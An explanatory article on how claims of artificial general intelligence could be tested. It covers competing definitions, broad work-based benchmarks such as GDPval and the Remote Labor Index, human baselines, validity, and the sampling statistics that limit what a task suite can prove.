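# Testing for artificial general intelligence: broad task suites, long-run outcomes and the limits of validation

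## What a test of general competence would have to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which tasks count, which people the system is compared with and how well it must perform. These differences began to matter a good deal in September 2026. On 3 September, the American company OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose processors OpenAI had used to train the model, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. His post, reproduced in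 The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, said that over 100,000 processors were behind Astra and 400,000 were coming next. Huang had already declared AGI's arrival once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed this out within the week and added that no generally accepted empirical test of AGI exists. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus complains of an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

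In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman acknowledges that AGI is a "blurry thing" and expects that the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross most people's threshold for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company's launch materials make no formal claim to AGI. Brockman therefore gave the public a personal judgement, which may well be correct, but readers have nothing to check it against.

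### Three definitions, read as claims

OpenAI's charter gives the best-known definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard separates this into two requirements. The system must be good at many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing every step. A tester would still have to decide, for example, whether "most" means most occupations, most hours worked or most of the wage bill, since a system might pass on one count and fail on another. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes the definition to require that, for almost any job, an employer would rather hire the AI than a person. That reading is strict, but it gives a tester something specific to look for.

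OpenAI has also used a looser wording in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which refers to systems "generally smarter than humans". Constantin (2026) gave this as the company's definition on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. This wording does not mention work or autonomy, so evidence about jobs would not obviously be relevant to whether a system meets it.

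Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) use two separate scales in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task; generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches some target standard (both definitions appear word for word in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025)). Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. The two scales replace the question "is it AGI?" with "how good is it, and over how wide a range?". The performance scale has several levels, most of them percentiles of skilled adults. The generality scale has two values, narrow and general, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized in 2025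 as too crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their alternative, which has five grades of breadth.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary lists a focus on potential rather than deployment among the DeepMind scheme's six principles. A system can therefore reach a level before anyone deploys it. Economic definitions are less compatible with this principle. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that they cannot be used to classify a system until there is evidence that it has replaced human labour.

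*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from another DeepMind group, sets the most demanding standard. It describes a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities people have as a historic milestone, and it divides those capabilities into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Because the standard requires all of these capabilities, one well-established gap is enough to refute a claim that a system meets it, whereas no single failure can refute a claim about "most" work.

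A system could satisfy the charter and fail this last standard. An agent might be unable to learn by practice as people do, but keep thorough notes on which client wants which invoice format, which supplier ships late and what went wrong with the last repair, and reread them before each job. That may be enough for most paid work, and if the agent outperforms human workers at most of it, it meets the charter's condition. But the same agent would not improve, even after 400 attempts, at telling apart two unfamiliar kinds of cell under a microscope, a skill people pick up over several hundred examples without being able to say how. By the standard of all human capabilities, it would fail at learning. Its place on DeepMind's generality scale would depend on how many tasks like the cell-sorting one the tester included.

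The example resembles a real disagreement. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, whereas present agents write notes. Brockman answered that it is a detail whether memory sits in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in a scratchpad, provided the system learns and adapts as one would expect. Burnell and colleagues could accept that, since they also look at what a system accomplishes rather than how. A test could still show whether notes are an adequate substitute for continued learning. The opposite mismatch is also possible, because speed of response is not among the ten faculties. A system could match people in all ten and still be too slow for anyone to employ.

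Aguilera Briones tried something similar on a larger scale. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition and one sceptical position, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions that measure task performance. It was not established under definitions based on capability levels, psychometric profiles or efficiency in acquiring skills. The economic definitions led to no verdict, and the sceptical position did not yield a yes-or-no answer. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence is older than Astra, so the verdicts may not hold today. The more useful finding is that overlapping evidence led to such different verdicts on the same claim.

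### The parts of a test

A task suite is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare systems. A benchmark consists of a task suite and its published procedure and scores. OSWorld 2.0, for instance, is a benchmark of how well a model operates a computer. According to Business Standard, Astra scored 72.6% on it and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes.

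Those numbers show that the newer model is better and faster than the older one, but judging whether it matches people requires a human baseline, which is the measured results of a stated group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools. They propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. A different group would produce a different baseline, so the same system could match one group and fall short of another.

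Most benchmarks score work as soon as the system submits it. An outcome test scores what later happens as a result, in the world or in a simulation. For example, a panel of retailers could mark a plan for opening a second shop this afternoon, while an outcome test would require opening the shop and checking its accounts in three years. The panel is quicker and far cheaper, but its judgment may be wrong.

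### Repeatable, relevant, predictive

People who say that a test "works" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

They may mean that the scoring is repeatable. Generative systems behave partly at random, and Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated attempts at one task can produce wildly different results, particularly when the task has many steps. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each attempt will fail at least three out of five attempts about 32% of the time. Running more attempts makes the result more stable but costs more. The tester must also keep the same harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 depending on whether the harness let it keep its own reasoning between moves. Both scores could be repeatable, but they measure two different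 systems built on the same model.

A test can produce repeatable scores and still have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. But OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to the test data while it developed the model, so exposure to the data may have contributed to the result, as Science News reported in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. The standard remedy is a held-out test, whose items stay private. By September 2026, Astra was scoring 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4.

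Keeping the items secret does not settle what the combined score of several good tests measures. A mathematics test may measure mathematics very well, and an office test may measure office work very well, without their total measuring general competence. The scores that the AGI Society collected for Astra include that 97.6% and also 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps. The average of the two is 69.5%, but it is hard to say what that average measures, and a tester who weighted the scores differently could get nearly any figure between 41.4% and 97.6%.

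A test of general competence would also have to show predictive validity, meaning that its scores forecast later results outside the test. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Science News that companies' published benchmark results help compare models but reveal little about their real-world capabilities. The article cites a study suggesting that GPT-4 could outperform physicians at diagnosis, and more detailed research that later found comparable models did far worse than doctors under conditions that imitated real practice. The error was to treat an exam score as a forecast. Those models are long out of date, but a better model does not by itself make that inference safe. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the cognitive tests they propose do not replace trials of a system in the work it will do.

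A variable can also predict an outcome without having construct validity. For example, a model's release date probably predicts its usefulness fairly well, but it isn't a measure of competence.

### The argument against full validation

A test of AGI counts as fully validated here if its scoring is repeatable, its score measures general competence, and the score predicts real-world results across everything the definition of AGI covers. There is an argument that nobody could ever fully validate such a test in practice. It is reconstructed here, drawing on Burnell and colleagues, Aguilera Briones and the AGI Society, none of whom states it in full.

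1. General competence is a claim about a very large task population, that is, the whole set of tasks at which the system is supposed to match people.
2. Any task suite that someone can afford to run is a sample from that population, and supports only limited conclusions about the rest.
3. For some tasks in the population, executive tasks above all, the evidence of success or failure is slow to arrive and noisy when it comes.
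4. Waiting for that evidence takes longer than the answer stays useful.
5. No substitute for waiting can be fully validated without waiting.
6. Therefore, full validation of a claim to general competence is impractical.

An executive task here means directing an organisation by setting goals, allocating money and people, and answering for the result. The "executive functions" among the ten faculties are executive in the psychologist's sense, which covers planning, inhibition and mental flexibility. Directing an organisation clearly falls within the charter's definition, since companies pay a great deal for it. Its results take years to appear, and they depend on rivals, interest rates and luck as well as on the person in charge.

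Huang's post illustrates the timing in premise 4. He counts four years from ChatGPT to Astra, with o1, an intermediate OpenAI model, in between. If someone had put the original ChatGPT in charge of a small firm in November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and agreed to judge it on five years of accounts, the result would still be a year away and few people would be waiting for it.

The conclusion is about evidence and leaves open whether AGI has arrived, so Brockman could accept all of it without changing his view. But if proof means full validation, the arrival of AGI cannot be called proved.

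There is an obvious objection to each premise. If a handful of underlying abilities accounts for success on nearly all tasks, the population in premise 1 is much smaller than it looks. A well-drawn sample can reveal a lot about a huge population, as in opinion polling, which would weaken premise 2. Simulated companies might reveal executive skill in days, contrary to premise 3. Results for an old model might also apply to its successors, so a late answer would still be useful, contrary to premise 4. Medicine relies on early measurements that previous trials have linked to later health, which suggests that a substitute for waiting, once checked against past cases, might work for new ones, contrary to premise 5. One could also accept all five premises and still question the need for full validation. Boards appoint chief executives without it, and partial validation may be enough for the decisions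 people have to make about AI systems.

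## Which tasks count, and which people set the standard

Premise 1 makes general competence a claim about a very large population of tasks, and judging its size requires some idea of which tasks belong to it. For paid work in the United States, the Department of Labor already maintains a list in O*NET, its database of occupations. In the current release, the *Task Statements* file has 18,838 rows, each describing one duty of one occupation. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the database has 923 occupations with data of their own, or about 20 tasks per occupation. A task is "core" if it rates at least 67% on relevance and 3.0 out of 5 on importance, and "supplemental" otherwise.

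This is probably the nearest thing to a list of what a system must do to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. A determined person could read it in a week or two.

### What the list leaves out

O*NET describes jobs, so it omits unpaid work. It covers a childminder's work but not a parent's, even if both do the same things. This omission is defensible when the question is about the labour market, but harder to defend when the standard is everything the human mind can do.

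The list also covers few tacit duties. One of a sheet metal worker's listed tasks is to maintain equipment and repair or modify it when necessary. Most of the skill is knowing when that is necessary, which the entry doesn't cover. No one would think to write down that a good worker notices when a customer's drawing must be wrong, or keeps two colleagues who dislike each other on different shifts.

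Finally, a task list cannot include jobs that do not exist yet. O*NET's August 2026 release added "emerging tasks" for 49 occupations, and its *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records an earlier update covering drone-related tasks in 55 occupations. But analysts can only add a task once somebody does it, so the list always lags behind the work. People move into new kinds of job before those jobs are listed, and a system that matched people across the board would have to do the same.

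Even the length of the list depends partly on how it was edited. An earlier edition of O*NET's *Task Statements* had 19,281 rows. The later edition has 443 fewer, presumably not because that many tasks disappeared from American work.

### Two suites of real work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used O*NET to choose the occupations for OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark. In each of the nine sectors that contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product, they selected the occupations with the largest wage bills among those done mainly on a computer. A language model labelled each O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, after weighting, were digital. They selected 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based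 on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file.

An expert from the same occupation grades a system by comparing its work with the professional's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. Two experts agree about 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of them calls a tie. In 2025, the experts judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

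The company Artificial Analysis runs the same dataset on newer models, but compares them only with each other. In late November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, on a scale that fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. The scale includes no human scores, so it can't be used to judge whether a model matches people.

Patwardhan and colleagues count 1,470 O*NET tasks, evidently for those 44 occupations. The 220 GDPval tasks that they published and used for the headline scores involve 208 of them, or 14%. They left out manual work and anything that requires extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. The requests are also unusually complete, whereas much of an office worker's day goes into finding out what a request really is. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints such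 as where in the files to find a figure, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the context. GPT-5 is an old model now, and its successors may cope better.

Two researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that builds benchmarks, disagreed about GDPval on its podcast. Tom Adamczewski thought it had failed as a leading indicator of automation, because the productivity statistics did not seem to reflect the scores. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, replied that the tasks are very self-contained. He took a high score as good evidence that people can hand over tasks of that kind, but thought it would have been foolish to expect automation of whole jobs to follow. Burnham seems right about what the test measures, but if so, the score covers only self-contained digital tasks, a much smaller category than "economically valuable work".

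*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on whole freelance projects. The researchers found O*NET a poor fit for freelance work, so they started with the 64 categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They bought most of the projects from freelancers who had already completed them, along with the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. After cleaning, they had 240 projects, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours, compared with 4 hours for the median GDPval task. Evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. They agree with each other more than 94% of the time. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private.

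In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its newest model, reported a score of 41.3% for that model, which would be about 95 of the 230 private projects. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

The two benchmarks, both careful studies, came out within weeks of each other in 2025 and compared AI systems with experienced professionals doing real paid work on computers. On GDPval, the best system came near parity with the professionals, while on the other benchmark the best system completed one project in forty to an acceptable standard. Part of the gap comes from grading, because tying with one professional is a different threshold from producing work a client would accept. But most of it probably comes from the choice of tasks. Mazeika and colleagues argue that GDPval concentrates on activities that many professions share,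 such as writing and web research, which models were already good at.

Mazeika and colleagues dropped categories that need physical presence, such as local photography, and projects that involve dealing with other people. They also dropped work that an evaluator would have to wait to judge, such as search engine optimisation, where the freelancer tries to move a website up the search results and finds out much later whether it worked. This was sensible, because a benchmark with a waiting period of months would be inconvenient to run, but it removed the tasks that premise 3 is about before anyone tested a model.

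Other suites include different tasks. Agents' Last Exam consists of long-running professional workflows in 55 fields, according to OpenAI, and the AGI Society lists a score of 59.3% for Astra. AutomationBench covers business software. In Artificial Analysis's version, an agent works in simulated online applications and gets credit for the share of its objectives it completes without breaking the rules. Anthropic reports scores of 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

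### Most of what?

Suppose that everyone accepted one list of tasks. A claim about "most" of them would still need weights. Imagine a small economy with five occupations and a system that outperforms people in two of them:

| Occupation | Hours worked per week | Hourly wage | Weekly wage bill | System outperforms people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 150 | $60 | $9,000 | Yes |
| Legal drafting | 100 | $90 | $9,000 | Yes |
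| Home care | 400 | $15 | $6,000 | No |
| Warehouse packing | 250 | $16 | $4,000 | No |
| Cooking | 100 | $20 | $2,000 | No |

The system outperforms people in 40% of occupations, which account for 25% of hours worked and 60% of wages. If work is weighted by wages, the system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and its maker can announce AGI.

Equal counting is also flawed because its result depends on how finely the list is divided. If statisticians split legal drafting into contracts, wills and leases, the system is ahead in four occupations out of seven, or 57%, though it has not improved. Wage weights avoid that problem, but wages respond to AI. If employers adopt the system and the wage bills for software and legal drafting fall by half, the system's share drops from 60% to 43%, and it no longer qualifies as AGI. A tester could prevent this by fixing the weights at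 an earlier year's wages, much as statisticians fix the basket of goods in a price index.

Proposals differ in whether they weight tasks by money or count them equally. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that his threshold for transformative AI is passing this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. GDPval combines the two methods by using wages to select occupations and then taking the same number of tasks from each. The Remote Labor Index has an "automation rate", which counts every project equally, and a separate measure of dollars earned. Its projects were worth $143,991 in total and the most expensive cost over $10,000, so a single project can be 7% of the money but 0.4% of the count.

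### Weighting every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to include everything. Their formula for the "universal intelligence" of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is anything that returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions, such as a maze, a chess opponent or a stock market. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.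 The weight is 1/1,024 if the shortest program is 10 bits long, and about a millionth if it is 20 bits long. Υ, the capital Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted total of V over all environments in E.

The formula therefore settles both which tasks belong to the population and how much each one counts. Fletcher and Khan find it attractive because it does not tie intelligence to human likeness or to any one domain. But nobody can compute it, mainly because of K. To prove that a program is the shortest one for an environment, one has to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will keep running without producing anything recognisable, and there is no general way to tell whether they would eventually produce the right output. The infinite sum is a lesser difficulty, since the weights shrink and one could stop adding early.

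The result also depends on the reference machine, meaning the computer or programming language in which program length is measured. Suppose one agent can only play chess and another can only solve mazes. If the shortest maze program on some machine has 10 bits and the shortest chess program has 14, the maze gets 16 times the weight and the maze-solver ranks as more intelligent. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 10 bits and the maze 14, which reverses the ranking. Real programs would be longer, but the arithmetic is the same. Theorists often ignore such differences because translating programs from one machine to another adds no more than a fixed number of bits. But the weights are exponential, so even ten bits changes a task's weight by a factor of 1,024, and an arbitrary choice of machine can determine the ranking just as an arbitrary choice of tasks can.

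Some researchers have tried to turn the idea into a usable test. The AGI Society lists the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, which measures how well an agent adapts across interactive environments generated by a program. Such a test can be run, but it again covers only a sample of environments. It also doesn't define a good score for a human.

### The museum of everything

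The best-known attack on general benchmarks is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021). The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything. After several rooms with odd categories, he reaches a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues think that benchmarks presented as measures of general ability are like this museum. Particular people assemble them from whatever data are available, and no theory of general ability determines which tasks go in. Such a finite collection cannot stand for everything, so they would prefer benchmarks with narrower claims.

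O*NET includes catch-all categories such as "Surgeons, All Other" and "Motor Vehicle Operators, All Other". Patwardhan and colleagues found no task statements for 47 of them. They dropped the catch-alls, reducing their list from 831 occupations to 761.

A finite suite omits some tasks, but that is not much of an objection by itself, since opinion polls omit nearly everyone too. Polling is possible because voters are a definite group from which a pollster can draw a sample. The damaging part of the critique is that "everything" is not a definite group of tasks. O*NET can serve as a list of tasks, with errors, for a claim about paid work as it is today. No such list exists for all human cognitive capabilities, so there is no way to say whether a suite represents them.

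Morris and colleagues concede that nobody could list all the tasks open to a sufficiently general intelligence, and conclude that an AGI benchmark should be a "living benchmark", with a procedure for generating and agreeing on new tasks. This is a fair answer to the complaint that any fixed suite goes stale. It does less about arbitrariness, because somebody still has to agree on the additions. Changing the tasks also makes scores harder to compare. If the 2028 benchmark contains different tasks from the 2026 one, a higher score may reflect a better system or an easier mix of tasks, unless the testers run the old systems and human baselines again on the new tasks.

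Burnham's reply is more practical. Asked on the Epoch AI podcast whether an AGI benchmark could exist, he said that one could join many benchmarks into a "mega-benchmark", which he thought was possible to build but would be very expensive. GDPval's figures give a rough estimate of the cost. An average task takes a professional $361 worth of time, and one grading costs $86, both at median wages. GDPval uses nine gradings per task for each model. One such task for every statement in O*NET would therefore cost about $21 million for the first model and about $15 million for each later model. A large AI company could afford this. The estimate is surely too low, since it ignores the cost of writing and checking the tasks, and many of them are physical and would need workshops, kitchens and patients. But someone could build the benchmark even at ten times the price.

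So the number of possible tasks does not by itself make a broad test infeasible, as long as the claim is about listed jobs and the tasks are short. Premise 1 still holds in the sense that every definition of AGI covers far more tasks than any existing suite. The serious expense comes from long tasks and from the people whose results a system has to match.

### Which people?

Fletcher and Khan observe that company definitions of AGI leave open whether the system should match the best human at each task, a random human or the average of humanity, and that some discussions seem to compare it with many people working together. The choice can determine whether a system counts as "human level". On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, experts with doctorates score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to Artificial Analysis. A model that scored 50% would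 beat the non-experts but not the experts. Current models score higher than both groups, and Burnham dates the benchmark's saturation to the winter of 2025, meaning that scores were by then so near the maximum that it no longer separated systems.

Burnell and colleagues would calculate what percentage of their sample, adults with at least an upper secondary education, the system outperforms in each of the ten faculties. In their scheme, a system above the median in all ten counts as matching at least half of the sample. But the half it beats at memory need not be the half it beats at reasoning, so very few individuals may be below it in everything. The median adult is a reasonable standard for things that nearly all adults do, like remembering a conversation or guessing what a friend is upset about, but far too low a standard for specialised work. The median adult cannot translate a Polish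 contract into Korean, so a system that gets one clause in ten right would exceed that standard even though its translation would be unusable.

A well-educated adult is a somewhat higher standard. Mazeika and colleagues mention a framework by Hendrycks and colleagues that measures general cognitive ability against such adults, and contrast it with their own comparison with freelancers from many specialisms. Requiring a good education raises the bar for vocabulary and mathematics, but a tester still has to decide whether to recruit historians or chemists, and for many tasks that choice would matter more than the level of education.

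On the performance scale of Morris and colleagues, "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. For writing in English, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English. This resolves the problem of the Polish contract, because only translators between the two languages would count. It also makes the percentile depend heavily on who counts as "skilled". Suppose 1,000 people in a town know the rules of chess, 50 of them play in tournaments, and a program beats all the casual players and 10 of the tournament players. The program is Expert if the comparison group is everyone who knows the rules, because it is at the 96th percentile, but it falls below Competent if the group is tournament players,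 where it is at the 20th.

Specialists set the highest standard. GDPval accepted fewer than one in ten of the professionals who applied to write tasks, and the freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. No one person could meet this standard across a whole suite, since even a good lawyer would fail the nurse's tasks. A system that matched specialists in all 44 of GDPval's occupations would be far more capable than any individual. Specialists are still the right comparison for an employer, who would otherwise hire one. Measuring a system against the single best specialist in the world is very hard, because the best of 50 people in a sample is a poor guide to the best of all. Partly for this reason, Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's maximum. They add that even a system at that level in every faculty would need further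 scrutiny.

### What a human baseline costs

Most of these standards require results from many people on each task, but the work-based suites generally have results from only one. GDPval compares a system's work with one professional's, and the Remote Labor Index compares it with one freelancer's. These comparisons show how often evaluators find the AI's work as good as a particular person's, but they cannot be used to calculate a percentile.

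Mazeika and colleagues saved money by buying existing work. The projects had cost an average of $633 to produce, and freelancers sold samples of their past work for an average of $41. But freelancers choosing what to sell are unlikely to offer a job that went wrong, so whatever the AI produces is compared with a human baseline made up of successes.

A proper distribution would cost much more. With 50 people per task, an average GDPval task would cost about $18,000 and an average Remote Labor Index project about $32,000, or $7.6 million for all 240. These sums are still manageable, but the cost rises in proportion to the length of the task. At GDPval's average rate of about $54 an hour, a task that takes one person a working year would cost over $110,000 per attempt, or about $5.6 million for 50 attempts. Human attempts at a suite of a hundred such tasks would cost more than half a billion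 dollars. Some of the 50 people would also quit, and it would be difficult to make sure that the rest worked for a year without help from AI.

Testers therefore rely on estimates. In GDPval, the professionals reported their own completion times, and other experts checked them. At Epoch AI, Adamczewski has been developing MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a system has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. He thinks that one of the tasks, based on a program of about 16,000 lines, would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, but he calls this guess "extremely speculative", and no one has paid an engineer to test it. The long tasks in METR's suite are also short of human data, so hardly any exists for the tasks where a human comparison would be most interesting.

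Almost no tests cover executive tasks. GDPval includes some work that executives recognise. A retail executive with 15 years' experience told Patwardhan and colleagues that the tasks mirrored the executive's regular work, and mentioned revenue forecasts, competitive analysis and presentations for senior management. These are documents, which an expert can grade in an hour or two. GDPval doesn't test whether someone can decide from the forecast to close eleven shops, persuade the board, and still be in charge when the lease on a twelfth comes up for renewal.

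A human baseline for running a company is hard to establish, partly because of the money involved and partly because the task can't be repeated under the same conditions. Fifty engineers can each rebuild the same program, whereas a chief executive's decisions change the company that the next one would inherit. Business history supplies thousands of results, but they are not a baseline, because every executive had a different firm, different rivals and different luck.

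## What success on a sample of tasks can prove

Opinion polling suggests an obvious objection to premise 2, the claim that a sample of tasks supports only limited conclusions. A pollster who questions 1,000 randomly chosen voters can estimate a party's support to within about three percentage points, and this margin is almost the same whether the country has one million voters or a hundred million. The same arithmetic applies to tasks. If a tester draws 400 tasks at random from a list and a system succeeds at 360 of them, its success rate on the whole list is probably between 87% and 93%, however long the list is.

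A random sample can therefore establish an average. But an average is often not what people want to know.

### An average, a majority and a clean record

Two systems could both score 60% on a suite of 100 tasks but differ in reliability. A steady system always succeeds at 60 of the tasks and always fails at the other 40, while an erratic one has a 60% chance of success at every task. An employer could leave the steady system unsupervised on its 60 kinds of work but would need to supervise the erratic one on all 100.

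A claim that a system succeeds at most tasks, like the one in OpenAI's charter, needs more evidence than a claim about its average success, because the system has to attempt each task many times. The tester has to set a standard for success at a single task, then check whether the system meets it on each task in a random sample. If the system meets the standard on 65 of 100 sampled tasks, it probably does so on between 55% and 74% of the whole list, which is enough to say "most".

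A hospital that wants to hand over its pharmacy to an AI system needs to know that the system will make no serious mistake on any task. If the pharmacy fills 1,000 prescriptions a day, a system with a 99.9% success rate gets an average of one wrong each day, and the success rate doesn't show whether that mistake is a misspelt label or a fatal dose.

A milder example comes from Epoch AI's software benchmark *MirrorCode*, where one task is to rebuild gotree, a toolkit for biologists. The best versions produced by AI models passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The benchmark counts a program as solved only if it passes every test, so strictly speaking these versions failed, although Epoch considers them near-perfect. The failed test concerned a niche command for editing date annotations, but the score would have been the same if it had concerned the command that saves the user's work.

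### The rule of three

Suppose that a system attempts n tasks, which the tester has drawn at random and independently, and fails none of them. Let p be its failure rate on the whole population. The chance of passing one randomly drawn task is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5%, so the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the clean run is the one for which

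(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system passes all 300 tasks in a random sample, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. On a list of 19,000 equally weighted tasks, roughly the length of O*NET's, 1% is 190 tasks. A company could truthfully announce a perfect score on the sample while its system was still unable to do 190 other tasks on the list.

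The 190 tasks are an upper bound on failures, and the true number may well be zero. The test does not show which tasks the system might fail. A single failure among the 300 sampled tasks would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or 300 tasks in the full set.

Larger samples help, but slowly. To be 95% sure that the list contains no bad tasks, a tester would have to try 95% of it, or 18,050 tasks, because a smaller sample would miss a single bad task more than one time in twenty. This assumes that the system always fails at the bad task. If it fails only once in a hundred attempts, the rule of three requires about 300 attempts without a failure at every task, or 5.7 million in all. Grading each attempt once, at GDPval's figure of $86 per grading, would cost about $490 million.

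A claim about every occupation also requires many tests. To bring the bound down to 1% in each of O*NET's 923 occupations, a tester would need 276,900 passes without a failure. The database lists only about 20 tasks per occupation, so each task would have to appear in many versions.

### Related tasks and wrong answer keys

Versions of the same task cause a problem of their own, because the rule of three assumes independent draws. If a system can write a sales forecast for a shoe shop, it can probably write one for a hat shop, so the hat shop adds little evidence. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. For tasks that come in groups of m,

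effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ, the Greek letter rho, is the correlation between results within a group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

The public part of MirrorCode has 132 tasks, but they come from only 22 programs, each of which the system has to rebuild in six programming languages. If results in the six languages were independent, passing all 132 tasks would put the failure rate below about 2.3%. If they always agreed, the tasks would count as only 22 independent successes, and the upper bound would be about 13%. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 38 independent tasks, and the bound is about 8%. At the same correlation, 300 tasks in groups of six count as about 86, and the possible failures on the long list rise from 190 to 665.

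Mistakes in a test also limit what it can establish. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from history to genetics, contain errors (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). A system with perfect knowledge would therefore score around 93%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the answer key. Even a much lower error rate is too high when testing whether a system is 99% reliable. If the answer key is wrong for 1% of items, a random set of 300 will contain three such items on average, and a perfect system has only a 5% chance of having all its answers marked correct. Errors can also raise a system's score, as when a careless grader accepts bad work.

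METR groups tasks by how long they take people. Thomas Kwa, a researcher there, thinks that measuring 99% reliability would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, and far less than 1% label noise, meaning broken, unfair or wrongly marked tasks. METR's original suite had about 170 tasks in total. Kwa wants diverse tasks because a narrow set might omit the kind of task that the system fails in use. With too much noise, every system's score might level off at 98%, and the test would show none of them reaching 99% on tasks of any length.

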